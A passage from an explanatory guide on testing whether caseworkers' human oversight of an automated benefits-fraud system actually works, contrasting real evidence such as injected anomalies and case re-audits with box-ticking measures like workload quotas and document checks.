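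| Time for review | None, unless someone compares workloads with the limits | Workload quotas, no competing tasks, and breaks after demanding decisions |
| Interface | Usability and accessibility tests with operators, and measured reaction times | Override buttons that are easy to reach, and masking of unnecessary personal data |
| Auditing | Analysis of recorded overrides, and internal or independent audits that re-examine cases | Audits that check only whether documents exist |
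| Vigilance | Accuracy and speed on injected anomalies | A plan to inject them |
| Sampling | Re-examined samples that include different outcomes | A stated sampling rate |

Items in the right-hand column can still be worth having. Caseworkers need a workload limit, and it may well improve their decisions, but ticking the box doesn't show that their decisions have improved. A few items could even do harm. Displaying confidence scores, for instance, could mislead caseworkers, because a score of 81 at the benefits office meant a 35% chance of an irregular claim.

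Agreement between caseworkers and fast reaction times are also limited evidence that oversight works. Two caseworkers who always agree may be making the same mistake, and an operator who reacts quickly may be skilled or may not be reading.

An office with little time could start with three of the items: injecting anomalies, testing caseworkers without the system, and measuring how oversight affects decisions. If the injected cases include both correct and wrong outputs, they provide both rates in the break-even formula. The other two items let the office compare people alone, the system alone, and both together. The office would still need the documents in the right-hand column, because a regulator will ask who was responsible when the tests went badly.
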